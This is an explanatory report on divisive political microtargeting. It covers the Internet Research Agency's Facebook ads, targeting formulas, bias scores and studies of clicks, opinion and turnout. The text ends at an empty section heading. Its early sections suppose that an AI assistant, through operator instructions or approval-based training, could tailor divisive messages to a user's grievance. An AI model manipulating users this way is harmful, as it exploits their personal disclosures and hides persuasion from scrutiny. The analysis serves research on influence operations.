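# Targeting divisive messages by personal attributes, from social-media advertising to AI assistants

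## What audience selection is and why AI assistants raise the question again

Audience selection means deciding who receives a message. Magazines, direct-mail firms and political campaigns practised it long before the internet. Social-media companies then made it cheap and precise by letting any advertiser choose recipients by age, place, interests and many other recorded facts. People now tell AI assistants such as ChatGPT similar facts in ordinary conversation, which raises the question of whether an assistant could do the selecting.

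In August 2017 a Facebook page named Secured Borders, which campaigned against immigration, advertised for followers. Its owners targeted the advertisement at people who liked the Fox News presenters Sean Hannity, Tucker Carlson, Laura Ingraham and Bill O'Reilly, or who followed the channel, according to an NBC News analysis carried by Euronews (2018). Some years later, one of those viewers might ask an AI assistant for help with a housing application and add that families who arrived last year have gone ahead of him in the queue. Because he has expressed his resentment in the message, the reply can take account of it without anyone looking up which presenters he likes.

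Secured Borders belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, owned the company. The second volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the agency acted at the Kremlin's direction, and that its paid advertisements, which cost about $100,000 over two years, were a minor part of its work compared with its far more numerous free posts. The advertisements matter here because Facebook handed them over with the instructions for who should see them.

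### The terms, with one invented message

An attribute is a recorded or inferred fact about a person (age, town, an interest in hunting, a political leaning) that a system can use to select people. Facebook lets an advertiser combine attributes to include some people and exclude others. *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (Ribeiro, Saha and colleagues, 2018) calls such a combination a targeting formula. The Daily Beast described one that the Russian agency wrote for a group named Defend the 2nd. It selected people in the United States, aged 18 and over, whose interests included the National Rifle Association, Gun Owners of America and "Concealed carry in the United States".

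Suppose a river divides a town and the council closes the fire station on the north bank. A campaign group writes one sentence: "They closed our fire station and kept theirs."

If the group pays to show that sentence to homeowners north of the river and excludes everyone south of it, it is using audience selection. Everyone who sees the message reads the same words. Message tailoring changes the words to suit the reader. Northerners get the sentence above, while southerners read that people on the north bank want to take their fire engines. Microtargeting is audience selection aimed at small groups that share several attributes, often with tailoring added, so that parents of infants on three northern streets get one version and retired firefighters get another.

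Few advertisers can afford to reach everyone they target, so the platform chooses who among them sees the ad. Say the group names 20,000 northern homeowners and has money for 4,000. Facebook's software then picks the 4,000, a process called delivery optimisation. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software serves both the advertiser's stated goal, such as clicks, and the platform's own goals, such as time spent on the site. If retired men click most on sentences about fire stations, the audience shifts towards retired men, even though nobody entered age or sex in the formula. The European Union's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising also distinguishes targeting from delivery. It defines "targeting techniques" as the use of personal data to address or exclude particular people, and "ad-delivery techniques"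 as automated optimisation that increases an advertisement's reach.

Contextual targeting needs no profile. The group buys the space beside the local newspaper's article on the closure, and whoever reads the article sees the sentence. This is the oldest of the methods. Sapiezynski and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who wants to reach men and buys a page in *Men's Health*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, partly uses this method by matching the advertisements beneath some answers to the subject of the conversation. A chat about the fire station reveals more about a person than reading an article about it does, because the chat consists largely of the person's own words, including their complaint. A system that matches on context alone can therefore pick up a grievance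 (a person's sense that they or their group have been wronged) without consulting a stored profile.

A message is divisive when groups on different sides of an issue react to it in sharply different ways. Ribeiro and colleagues measured this by asking liberals and conservatives about the same advertisements. The word therefore describes how people react to a message, and a divisive message can be true, as the fire-station sentence may well be.

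### The chain from data to onlookers

Selection of this kind has the same working parts on Facebook and in an assistant, though different people and programs fill them.

| Part | Facebook advertisement | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data about a person | Profile entries, likes, activity on and off the site | The user's own words, stored memory, account details |
| Attribute | A category on the advertiser's menu | A conclusion from the user's words, often with no label |
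| Decision to send | The advertiser's formula, then the platform's delivery software | Someone's instructions to the assistant, or a habit that the model acquired in training |
| Message | Text and image that the advertiser prepared in advance | Text that the model generates for one user |
| Response | A view, a click, a share | A reply, which becomes new data at once |
| Who else can see it | Others in the audience, the platform, and since 2018 users of Facebook's public archive of political advertisements | The company that runs the service, and anyone to whom the user shows the chat |

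An attribute inferred from data can be false and still select an audience well. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that Facebook's category for people interested in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club* consisted mostly of Black users. They suspect that Facebook's software had confused the film with a radio show of the same name. An advertiser who wanted to reach or avoid Black users could still use the category, because it grouped similar people together. A false attribute is less likely to work for an assistant, because it replies to one person at a time and a wrong inference about that person makes the reply wrong for its only reader.

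The two columns differ most in who decides to send a message. On Facebook, the advertiser who typed the formula decides. With an assistant, the decision may come from an operator (the company, campaign or person that sets the assistant up and writes its instructions), and an operator can have political aims. It is also possible that nobody in particular decides. A recommendation system, the software that ranks posts, videos or products for each user by predicted response, can send angry material to angry people simply because they respond to it. A company that trains an assistant on its users' approval could in principle get a similar result without anyone asking for it.

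### How facts about a user reach an assistant

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which generates each reply from the text the service feeds into it. That text contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything the service adds about the user. Leaving aside later training, the model retains nothing when a conversation ends, so a fact carries over to a later conversation only if the surrounding software stores it and feeds it in again.

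The current conversation is the simplest source, and it is available even for a user with no account or history. The man with the housing application stated his grievance in one sentence, and the assistant can use it in every later reply in that chat.

Stored memory is newer and has changed quickly. When OpenAI introduced it in April 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved details when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 the company added a background process that compiles notes from past chats without any request, and in June 2026 it began to release a much more capable version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The rest of the information comes from account data and linked services. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region, and adds that ChatGPT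 may use the name on the account. Users can correct what the service has stored, or turn memory off.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained their records under European privacy law and donated them. In 96 per cent of cases, the researchers found no request from the user to save anything, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and so may have missed a few indirect requests. Fifty-two per cent of the memories contained something psychological: a goal, an intention, a feeling or a belief. One, for example, recorded that a user had felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

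Dash and colleagues contrast this with older platforms, which gather data on behaviour to sort people into the broad segments that advertisers buy. An assistant that works with one person over a long period needs to know that person's aims and convictions. The material it gathers is therefore richer, but most of it has little to do with politics. Among the psychological entries, 73 per cent recorded wishes and preferences and only 11 per cent recorded beliefs. About 7 per cent of all entries fell into categories that European law specially protects, which include political opinion, but the most common of these was health. The 7 per cent figure is rough because another language model classified the entries and agreed with human readers only about three-quarters of the time. Even so, it appears to conflict with OpenAI's stated policy of leaving sensitive details out of memory unless the user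 asks.

A stored fact is also not yet an attribute of the kind that the Russian advertisers used. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates two steps that are both commonly called "memory". It reserves that word for what a system extracts from the user's messages, and uses "inference" for conclusions that the user never stated. For example, "His father's factory closed in 2009" is a memory, while "He blames foreign competition, and would welcome a message that did the same" is an inference. Memories and inferences together form the user model, which is what an AI system has stored or inferred about the person it is talking to. A grievance may appear at either step, because some people state theirs outright and others only mention facts from which it could be guessed.

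This is why AI assistants raise again a question that the platforms had tried to settle. Facebook's main remedy after 2016 was to remove targeting options. It removed some 5,000 in August 2018, and in January 2022 it removed those that referred to causes, organisations or public figures connected with health, race, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation. Even on Facebook, advertisers could get around these removals. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that in the weeks before the 2022 midterm elections, political advertisers spent millions of dollars targeting interests that looked innocuous but whose followers lean heavily towards one party or one race. The remedy also requires a list of categories from which a company can remove the dangerous ones, and an assistant that works from a user's own sentences has no such list.

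### Three meanings of "comparable"

Whether an AI assistant could do targeting comparable to that of the Russian advertisements depends on whether one compares the ability to select an audience, the effect on opinion or the degree of concealment. Similarity in one respect would not establish similarity in the others.

An assistant has the ability to select an audience if it can pick out people who hold a given grievance about as reliably as a list of Facebook interests did. That standard is lower than the fame of the case suggests. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the agency never used Custom Audiences, the Facebook tool that lets an advertiser upload a list of named individuals, and Facebook told the senators that the targeting was "relatively rudimentary" and relied on broad places and interests. An assistant that can tell from a few paragraphs that its user resents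 immigration probably meets the standard. But the advertisers had another advantage, because they could show Secured Borders to strangers who had never heard of it, whereas an assistant, as people mostly use it today, replies to those who have already opened it.

A system can find exactly the right people for a message without changing their views, so its effect on those views needs separate evidence. *House Democrats release more than 3,500 Facebook ads created by Russians* (Jalonick, 2018) reports that one advertisement promising news about "bad" refugees drew five clicks from people interested in immigration or conservatism, and 163 when the agency aimed it at people interested in Syria, the Republican Party or politics. The change of audience may well explain the difference, though click counts alone don't show how many people saw each version. Nor do clicks show that the advertisement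 persuaded anyone, since people may click out of curiosity or anger, or because they already agree. Testing whether an assistant changes a user's view by appealing to a grievance requires comparing that reply's effect with the effect of a reply that ignores the grievance.

Concealment means keeping a message from people outside its audience. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that these people never see a targeted advertisement, so those most likely to object to it cannot report it. This is different from hiding the sender, which the agency also did by posing as Americans. An advertiser can use its real name and still conceal a message from most people. On Facebook, someone had to write a formula that excluded likely objectors, but a chat with an assistant excludes them by default. Other people don't see the chat, and there may be no second copy of the message for a journalist to find, because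 the model wrote it once, for one reader.

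## How the Russian advertisements of 2015 to 2017 selected their audiences

On 10 May 2018 the Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published the advertisements that Facebook had traced to the Internet Research Agency. The file for each advertisement shows its image and text, the page it linked to, its price in roubles, and how often people saw and clicked it. It also contains the targeting formula, which researchers could enter into Facebook's advertising system to see what kind of audience it selected.

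The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Exposing Russia's Effort to Sow Discord Online* counts 3,519 advertisements and more than 11.4 million Americans exposed to them. Ribeiro and colleagues studied 3,517, dating from June 2015 to August 2017. The agency created 617 of these in 2015, 1,867 in 2016 and 1,033 in 2017, so at least 29 per cent date from after the presidential election. Dutt, Deb and Ferrara (2018), in *Senator, We Sell Ads*, found only 2,600 that had been shown at least once. They also note that Facebook supplied the data and that nobody outside the company can check whether it is complete.

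The agency spent 85 per cent of its money on 10 per cent of the advertisements. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore concentrated on a "high impact" set of advertisements that ranked in the top tenth for at least one of cost, views, clicks or click rate. These 905 advertisements made up about a quarter of the total and received 84 per cent of all views. Choosing advertisements partly by their clicks favours targeting formulas that happened to find a willing audience, so figures for the 905 describe the agency's audience selection at its most successful.

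### Contact lists, look-alikes and attributes

Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by uploading a contact list, creating a look-alike audience or selecting attributes. The agency never uploaded contact lists. For a look-alike audience, an advertiser gave Facebook a list of people or pointed to those who had liked a page, and Facebook's software searched for other users who resembled them. Only about ten of the high-impact advertisements (1.1 per cent) used look-alike audiences, and the remaining 895 used attributes.

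Targeting by attributes requires the least of an advertiser. A contact list requires knowing specific people, and a look-alike audience requires an existing following of the right kind to copy. To use attributes, someone in St Petersburg needed only a rough idea of which Americans would welcome a message, and could then choose from Facebook's menu. The menu covered age, sex, place, language, political leaning, income, and habits such as buying new cars, as well as more than 240,000 interests.

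Sapiezynski and colleagues note that users state some of their interests and the platform infers others. Young Mie Kim, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explains that Facebook combined what people put in their profiles with the pages, groups and other things they had connected with, then generated terms to describe each person, which advertisers could search. Kim found in *Uncover* (2018) that about 73 per cent of the full set of advertisements used interests to select their audiences.

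### How a formula worked

On election day in 2016, the agency ran an ad under the name Williams & Kalvin, supposedly two video-makers from Atlanta. It told Black Americans that no candidate represented them and ended the ad with "Don't go to vote." The ad went to people interested in Martin Luther King Jr., the African-American Civil Rights Movement (1954–68), African-American history or Malcolm X.

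Because the interests in that list were joined by "or", a user with any one of them qualified, and every interest the agency added made the audience larger. To narrow an audience, an advertiser had to require a further condition or exclude people who had some attribute. One formula in Jalonick's report, which PBS carried, combined interests in peace, human rights, feminism and pacifism with the category "likely to engage with political content (liberal)". That category is Facebook's prediction about a person's behaviour, rather than something users enter in their profiles.

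Ribeiro and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the high-impact advertisements used at least two interests or behaviours, and that the longest formula contained 39 attributes. They call such formulas very complex, but a long formula is not necessarily precise, because 39 interests joined by "or" can reach a broad audience. The agency also did not need an exclude term to keep a message from most of the people who would dislike it, because an advertiser who includes only people interested in Malcolm X already leaves out nearly everyone else.

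The agency used 497 different attributes across the high-impact set, many of which stood in for ethnicity. The two most common were African-American history and the African-American Civil Rights Movement (1954–68), which appeared in 295 advertisements, or 32 per cent. Others included "Hispanidad", "Latin hip hop" and "Chicano movement". The agency sometimes used Facebook's ready-made category "African American (US)", but interests could select a similar audience and gave extra information about it. Kim argues that interests are the best available proxy for an issue public, meaning the people who care passionately about one issue. For example, a page called BM sent an advertisement on police brutality to people interested in Martin Luther King, Nelson Mandela, Malcolm X and Muhammad Ali. People with those interests need not be Black, but the interests probably reveal more about their concern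 with racial injustice than a census category would.

A page's name, by contrast, did not always indicate its audience. Kim describes one advertisement that the agency placed through two of its pages, American Made and Muslim Voice. Both versions went to people interested in Donald Trump, the Republican Party, the Tea Party and College Republicans.

### The suggestion tool

An advertiser needs local knowledge or help to find "Hispanidad" among 240,000 interests. Facebook had a tool that took one attribute and suggested others whose followers had a similar demographic make-up. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of the conservative website Townhall.com, where Facebook classed 79.5 per cent of the audience as very conservative. The tool's suggestions included The Daily Caller (67.1 per cent), RedState (84.3 per cent) and TheBlaze (59.6 per cent). An advertiser who knew of one such site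 could find the others without understanding American conservatism.

The evidence that the agency worked this way is indirect. Ribeiro and colleagues collected Facebook's suggestions for every attribute in the high-impact formulas, then counted how many of those suggestions appeared together in the same formula. In about 64 per cent of the advertisements, at least three did. One formula had 13 interests, including Islam, Ramadan and Islamism, and the tool suggested each of them in response to at least one of the others.

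The overlap shows that the agency could have used the tool, but it is not the strong evidence of exploitation that the researchers claim in their conclusion. Someone trying to reach Muslims might think of both Islam and Ramadan without help, and a tool that groups similar interests will tend to produce lists that people would write themselves. A record of what the agency's staff clicked while building each formula would settle the question, but the released files do not include one. The figure of about 64 per cent is therefore best read as the share of advertisements that could have drawn on the tool.

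### The bias score

A list of interests does not reveal who holds them. To find out, Ribeiro and colleagues used a feature that Facebook gives every advertiser, an estimate of how many active users match a formula before the advertisement runs. They entered the agency's formulas, ran no advertisements, and asked Facebook for the make-up of each audience by political leaning, race, sex, education, income, state and age. Then they compared each audience with Facebook's users in the United States as a whole:

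bias score = group's share of the audience − group's share of all US Facebook users

If African-Americans make up 40 per cent of an advertisement's audience, and they were about 15.5 per cent of US Facebook users, the score is 0.40 − 0.155 = 0.245, or roughly 0.25. A score of zero means that the formula neither favoured nor avoided the group. A negative score means that the group makes up a smaller share of the audience than of US Facebook users.

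Because the score is a difference, not a ratio, the same score can correspond to different degrees of selection. A score of 0.15 for African-Americans means that 30.5 per cent of the audience is African-American, almost double their normal share. For a group that made up 40 per cent of users, the same score would mean that its share rose by less than half.

About 70 per cent of the advertisements had an audience with more African-Americans than the baseline, and 82 per cent had one with more liberals. Scores were above 0.15 for African-Americans in 52 per cent of advertisements and for liberals in 41 per cent. The two results probably overlap, since an audience chosen for its interest in the civil rights movement is likely to lean liberal. Some formulas selected audiences that leaned just as heavily towards conservatives or Hispanic users, and audiences in general tilted slightly towards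 women and people aged 18 to 34. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also found that the agency targeted no group more than African-Americans, and that when it selected by place it aimed mainly at African-Americans in large metropolitan areas.

The selection was inexact. At a score of 0.25, six in ten of the people who qualified were not African-American. The agency's targeting made its advertisements more likely to reach a chosen group, often much more likely, but the audiences still included many people outside that group.

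Ribeiro and colleagues ran the formulas in 2018, up to three years after the agency wrote them. By then Facebook had withdrawn 11 per cent of the attributes. The researchers usually dropped the missing term and ran the rest of the formula, and they abandoned only six formulas. Users had also joined, left and picked up new interests in the meantime, so the scores for 2016 audiences are approximate.

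A bigger uncertainty is how the people who saw an advertisement differed from those who qualified to see it, because the bias score describes only the second group. The advertisements that ran cost an average of $38 and received an average of 16,482 views. A targeting formula built on African-American history almost certainly matched far more people than that, and Facebook's delivery software selected which of them saw the advertisement. If the software favoured the users most likely to click, the real audience may have been more lopsided than the score suggests.

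### What appeared on users' screens

Kim had collected data on who received which advertisements before Facebook disclosed the Russian purchases. From 28 September to 8 November 2016, nearly 10,000 volunteers ran a tool that worked like an ad-blocker but copied each advertisement to the researchers' server instead of hiding it. The tool recorded five million appearances of paid advertisements on Facebook. The volunteers also answered a survey, so Kim could compare the advertisements they received with their income, race and state.

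Kim (2018), in *Anonymous Facebook Groups Targeted Key Battlegrounds, WI, PA, and VA*, traced 228 groups. Only eight had reported to the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces American campaign-finance law. Kim classed another 121 as suspicious, typically because their pages had vanished or gone quiet after the election and no information about them existed elsewhere. Later disclosures identified 19 of the suspicious groups as Russian, and these placed 2,081 of the study's 36,961 advertisements, or 5.6 per cent. Kim's findings about who received divisive advertising therefore mostly concern other sponsors, many of them still unknown.

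Kim sorted the advertisements into eight subjects, such as guns, abortion and immigration, and looked for states whose residents received more than the national average. Pennsylvania stood out in five subjects, and Wisconsin and Virginia in four each. Donald Trump won both Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point. But advertisements about race were also unusually common in Indiana, Kentucky and Missouri, and those about LGBT issues in California and Maryland, none of which was closely contested.

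Households with incomes under $40,000 received more advertisements about immigration and racial conflict than average. White users received 43.7 per cent more immigration advertisements than the average for people of voting age. This is almost the reverse of the Russian formulas, which leaned towards African-Americans and liberals, so the answer to who was targeted depends heavily on whose advertisements one counts.

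Kim describes these patterns as targeting, but the tool recorded only which advertisements people received. If Pennsylvanians saw more advertisements about guns, the sponsor may have selected Pennsylvania or people interested in hunting, or Facebook's software may have shown Pennsylvanians more of these advertisements because they clicked on them. Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, knew the agency's instructions but not who received the advertisements.

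### Affirming identity, then discouraging the vote

The Russian files also show that the agency reused the same targeting terms as its messages changed. In the August 2018 memo *Beware*, Kim (2018) compared advertisements that shared these terms. Early ones praised Black culture or invited people to enjoy it. Later ones attacked Hillary Clinton, promoted the minor-party candidate Jill Stein or told people to stay at home.

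| Earlier advertisement | Later advertisement, same targeting terms | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Black is beautiful!" (14 January 2016) | Attack on a candidate (4 August 2016) | Nearly seven months |
| World record for the largest male afro (18 October) | "Vote Stein" (3 November) | 16 days |
| "Black girl magic!" (1 November) | Boycott the election (8 November) | One week |
| Pan-African art and design (17 October) | "He didn't vote" (15 November) | Four weeks, ending after election day |

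Kim interprets this as recruitment, in which the agency used harmless messages to find receptive people and build a relationship with them, then sent them political messages once the election was near. Kim found that the eleven agency groups that ran non-political advertisements switched to political content about 60 days before the vote. Between February and July 2016, non-political advertisements outnumbered political ones by roughly two to one.

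The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for a plan lasting months is weaker than it first appears. Only one of the four pairs spans more than a few weeks, and "He didn't vote" appeared a week after the 2016 election, too late to keep anyone from the polls. In the later and fuller report, Kim classed only 7.6 per cent of all the advertisements, fewer than 300, as non-political. Kim also writes that the agency sent both kinds of message to the same individuals, but the files show only that it used the same targeting terms, and Facebook's software could have picked different people each time. Someone who followed the page after the first advertisement could then have seen its unpaid posts, but the collection does not include those.

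Kim also found that the agency aimed advertisements for 205 of 234 rallies and other events at non-white people, liberals or likely Clinton voters, and those for the other 29 at white people, conservatives or likely Trump voters. Kim argues that the agency would have spread the invitations more evenly if it had wanted only to set Americans against one another. Dutt and colleagues, by contrast, think the length of the campaigns in the same collection and the way the agency promoted them suggest that it wanted to divide Americans more than to sway the election. The two aims are compatible, and a targeting formula cannot show which mattered more to the agency.

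In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) later returned to the advertisements from users' screens to see who received messages of this kind. They identified 59,771 advertisements from undisclosed sponsors that called for a boycott, gave false voting information, promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate the recipient was likely to support, and compared these with survey answers from 10,441 people. Non-white people in minority-majority counties of contested states received the most. They received four times as many as their white neighbours, according to *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, from the UW–Madison School of Journalism and Mass Communication.

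The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and party, so the fact that most non-white voters were Democrats does not fully explain it. But the statistical evidence for the combined effect of race, county and state is modest, with a P value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The definition of a suppression advertisement also depends partly on the recipient, because an attack on Clinton counts only when it reaches someone on her side. The sponsors were undisclosed groups of every kind, including the Russian agency.

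## What selection achieved in engagement, concealment and opinion

Choosing its audience well could have helped the agency get more clicks, keep messages away from people who would object, or change what recipients believed and did. The agency certainly got clicks. The evidence that it hid its messages from likely critics is weaker, and most researchers who looked for an effect on opinions or votes found little or none.

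### Clicks

An advertisement's click-through rate is the number of clicks it receives divided by the number of times it appears. Ribeiro and colleagues calculated the rate for every Russian advertisement that had run and found an average of 10.8 per cent. Three-quarters of the advertisements had rates above 5.6 per cent. The researchers compared this average with one of 0.9 per cent for Facebook advertisers, published by the marketing firm WordStream in April 2018. They concluded that the agency had targeted its advertisements very efficiently.

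The high click-through rate is not in much doubt. Dutt and colleagues analysed the same files separately and found a median of 10.24 per cent. Dividing total clicks by total views also gives a high rate, about 9.2 per cent. This avoids a problem with averaging the advertisements' individual rates, which can mislead because an advertisement with a handful of views counts as much as one with a million.

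The comparison with 0.9 per cent is much less reliable, because WordStream's average covers industries such as retail (1.6 per cent) and finance (0.56 per cent), whose advertisers often want people to leave Facebook and buy something. About 84 per cent of the agency's advertisements led to another Facebook page, a much smaller step for a user. The agency also promoted musicfb.info, a website that invited visitors to install a browser extension. Ribeiro and colleagues record 85 clicks from 24,623 views for that site, a rate of about 0.35 per cent. This request was closer to what a business makes, and the rate was below the business average, though one site is weak evidence.

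The two figures may also be counts of different things. Facebook gives advertisers a broad count of clicks, which includes likes and clicks to expand the text, and a narrower count of link clicks. The released files give a single click count for each advertisement. Dutt and colleagues take it to mean link clicks, but if it is the broad count and WordStream used the narrow one, some of the tenfold gap comes from the difference in definition.

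Rates also varied widely within the collection. Dutt and colleagues sorted the advertisements into 21 themes and found a rate of 13.8 per cent for the 71 that opposed immigration, against 3.8 per cent for the 56 that supported American Muslims. The sender and the platform were the same, so the difference must come from the message, the audience or both. The agency usually changed the message and audience together, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of audience contributed.

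Silva, Giovanini and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Ad Engagement in the Russian Active Measures Campaign of 2016*, examined what distinguished the most-clicked advertisements. They separated the 432 with at least 2,188 clicks from 2,854 others, then tested 41 features, including cost, length and emotional tone. Spending was the best predictor in five of their six statistical models. The most-clicked advertisements cost 7,311 roubles on average, compared with 917 for the others. However, the researchers counted total clicks rather than clicks per view, so higher spending may have produced more clicks simply by buying more views.

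The most-clicked advertisements were also shorter, averaging 163 characters against 270, and slightly more positive in tone. Dutt and colleagues compared click rates instead and found that the more successful advertisements were less positive. Both results can be true if positive advertisements reached more people but a smaller share of those people clicked. Neither result shows much about selection, and none of the 41 features that Silva and colleagues tested described the targeting formula.

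If Kim is right about recruitment, a click that led someone to follow a page was useful to the agency even if the advertisement changed nobody's mind.

### Keeping messages from people who would object

Ribeiro and colleagues showed the agency's advertisements to people it had not targeted, to learn who would have objected. They used the 485 high-impact advertisements that ran before the 2016 election in three online surveys. The surveys had 2,886 respondents in total, who roughly matched the make-up of the American population, and each respondent saw ten advertisements. One survey asked whether people would report the advertisement to the platform, another whether they approved of its message, and the third whether they could find false claims in it.

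The researchers then measured divisiveness in two ways:

within-group divisiveness = spread of one group's answers ÷ spread of everyone's answers

between-group divisiveness = gap between the two groups' average answers ÷ largest possible gap

"Spread" here means the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their average. A within-group score below 1 means that liberals, for example, agreed with one another more than respondents as a whole did. The between-group score runs from 0 to 1. Approval ran from −2 to +2, so if liberals averaged +1 and conservatives −1, the gap would be 2 out of a possible 4, a score of 0.5.

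| Survey question | Within-group, liberals | Within-group, conservatives | Between-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you report it? | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Do you approve of it? | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Does it make false claims? | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

About a fifth of the advertisements scored above 0.5 between groups, which the researchers call severe. One of these, which mostly liberals would have reported, described 20 million people living illegally in the United States as parasites. Another, which mostly conservatives would have reported, invited people to march in Baltimore on the anniversary of Freddie Gray's death. The collection also included messages that both sides approved of, such as a quotation from Martin Luther King about love driving out hate.

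Each survey aimed for only about 15 answers per advertisement. Since 40 per cent of respondents were liberal and 40 per cent conservative, each score compares roughly six people from each side. If three in ten people in each group would report an advertisement, random samples of six would still differ by about 0.2 on average by chance, which is close to the 0.24 in the table. The approval score of 0.34 is further from what chance would produce. The surveys are therefore more reliable for the collection as a whole than for any single advertisement.

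Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the agency tended to aim messages at the political side that approved of them. They compared Facebook's estimate of the share of liberals in each advertisement's potential audience with liberals' survey answers, and did the same for conservatives. For approval, the correlation was 0.41 for liberals and 0.32 for conservatives, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

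The correlations for reporting were −0.17 for liberals and −0.15 for conservatives, meaning that each group was less willing to report advertisements whose audiences contained more of that group. These correlations are statistically significant but weak. The two measures share 2 or 3 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation), compared with 17 per cent for liberals' approval. The true link may be stronger, because noisy survey answers pull correlations towards zero. The respondents were also liberals and conservatives in general, and someone whom Facebook listed as interested in Malcolm X may have been more likely than the average liberal to welcome a post about police violence.

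At most, the agency's audiences leaned slightly towards people who would not report a message. Any advertiser who looks for sympathisers will also miss many critics, so this does not show that the agency set out to avoid complaints. It also does not show that the advertisements escaped complaints, because the survey question was hypothetical and the released files do not record how many users reported each advertisement. For false claims, the researchers found no significant correlation, although they conclude that the agency targeted people who were more likely to believe its messages.

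An advertiser could still have benefited greatly from hiding the advertisements. For more than 73 per cent of them, at least a fifth of respondents said they would report the advertisement. Showing the same messages to a cross-section of Americans would have risked many complaints.

### Opinions after contact with the agency on Twitter

The best-known studies of the agency's effect on opinion concern its free posts on Twitter. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in October 2017 and again a month later. Twitter gave the researchers a list of the agency's accounts, so they could see who had interacted with one between the surveys, for example by liking its posts or following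 it.

Bail and colleagues looked for changes in six measures of people's feelings about the other party, their political views and the political accounts they followed. None changed significantly. But only 44 people had their first contact with the agency during that month, and the researchers compared them with 1,106 others. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest change. The researchers also ran a longer comparison, from February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had been in contact with the agency. The larger group roughly halves the margin of error, and they again found no effect, though they could test only how liberal or conservative people called themselves.

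The people most likely to interact with the agency's accounts followed politics closely and had Twitter feeds that already leaned heavily to their own side. Bail and colleagues suggest the agency may have failed to polarise Americans because it mostly reached people who were already polarised. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* treats this as a weakness of the estimate, since those who saw the agency's material already differed from everyone else.

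A larger study covers the 2016 election itself. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 Americans three times, in April 2016, just before the vote and after it. They also collected the posts made in the eight months before election day by every account these people followed. Seventy per cent of all appearances of the Russian agency's posts were in the feeds of one per cent of the respondents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations.

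Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between the agency's posts and changes in people's views on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates stood, or in how they voted. They estimate that the posts changed support for Donald Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. For comparison, Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points. They could also rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for nearly all the opinion measures. They stress that their data are observational and cannot firmly establish cause, and that a post in someone's feed may have gone unread.

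Even a perfect study of these tweets would be limited evidence about the Facebook advertisements, because the two reached different audiences in different ways. The agency paid Facebook to find people who matched a description, whereas most people on Twitter saw the agency's tweets because someone they followed had shared them. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these tweets in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, while the Facebook audiences leaned towards African-Americans and liberals. We can therefore learn most from the Twitter results about people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway, and very little about a Black voter in Milwaukee who saw an advertisement telling her to stay at home.

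### Turnout among people who saw suppression advertisements

Kim and colleagues matched the paid advertisements on each volunteer's screen to official voting records. They compared people who had seen at least one voter-suppression advertisement with people who had seen none, weighting the unexposed group so that the two groups matched on 35 characteristics. After weighting, turnout was 1.86 percentage points lower among those who had seen the advertisements. When the researchers compared only people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the gap grew to 5.7 per cent, but such exact matching discards most of the sample.

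It is less clear whether the advertisements caused the gap. Kim and colleagues are only partly right that, because people do not choose which advertisements they see, their preferences cannot explain who saw what. Advertisers selected people by interests they had shown, and Facebook's software may then have favoured the ones most likely to click. An advertiser who finds people who feel that no candidate represents them has also found people who are less likely to vote, with or without the advertisement, so good targeting can look like persuasion in the data. Matching on 35 characteristics removes the problem only if those characteristics capture the disaffection that the advertiser was looking for.

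The larger numbers attached to the study need more caution. In a brief for journalists, Kim and colleagues equate the result with 4.7 million fewer votes. That is about 1.9 per cent of all American adults, so the figure would hold only if every adult had seen a suppression advertisement. The brief also gives turnout as 14.2 per cent lower among non-white voters in minority-majority counties of contested states than among "their counterparts". According to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper in Madison, Kim said this was the gap between those voters and white voters in the same states, and that the gap between white and non-white voters in 2016 was about 12 per cent. If so, most of the 14.2 per cent is the ordinary difference in turnout between the groups, and the figure cannot be used to estimate the advertisements' effect.

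The 1.86-point figure is the best available evidence that suppression advertising in general may have kept some people from voting. It is not an estimate of the Russian agency's effect, because the agency was only one of the sponsors.

### Experiments with ordinary political advertising

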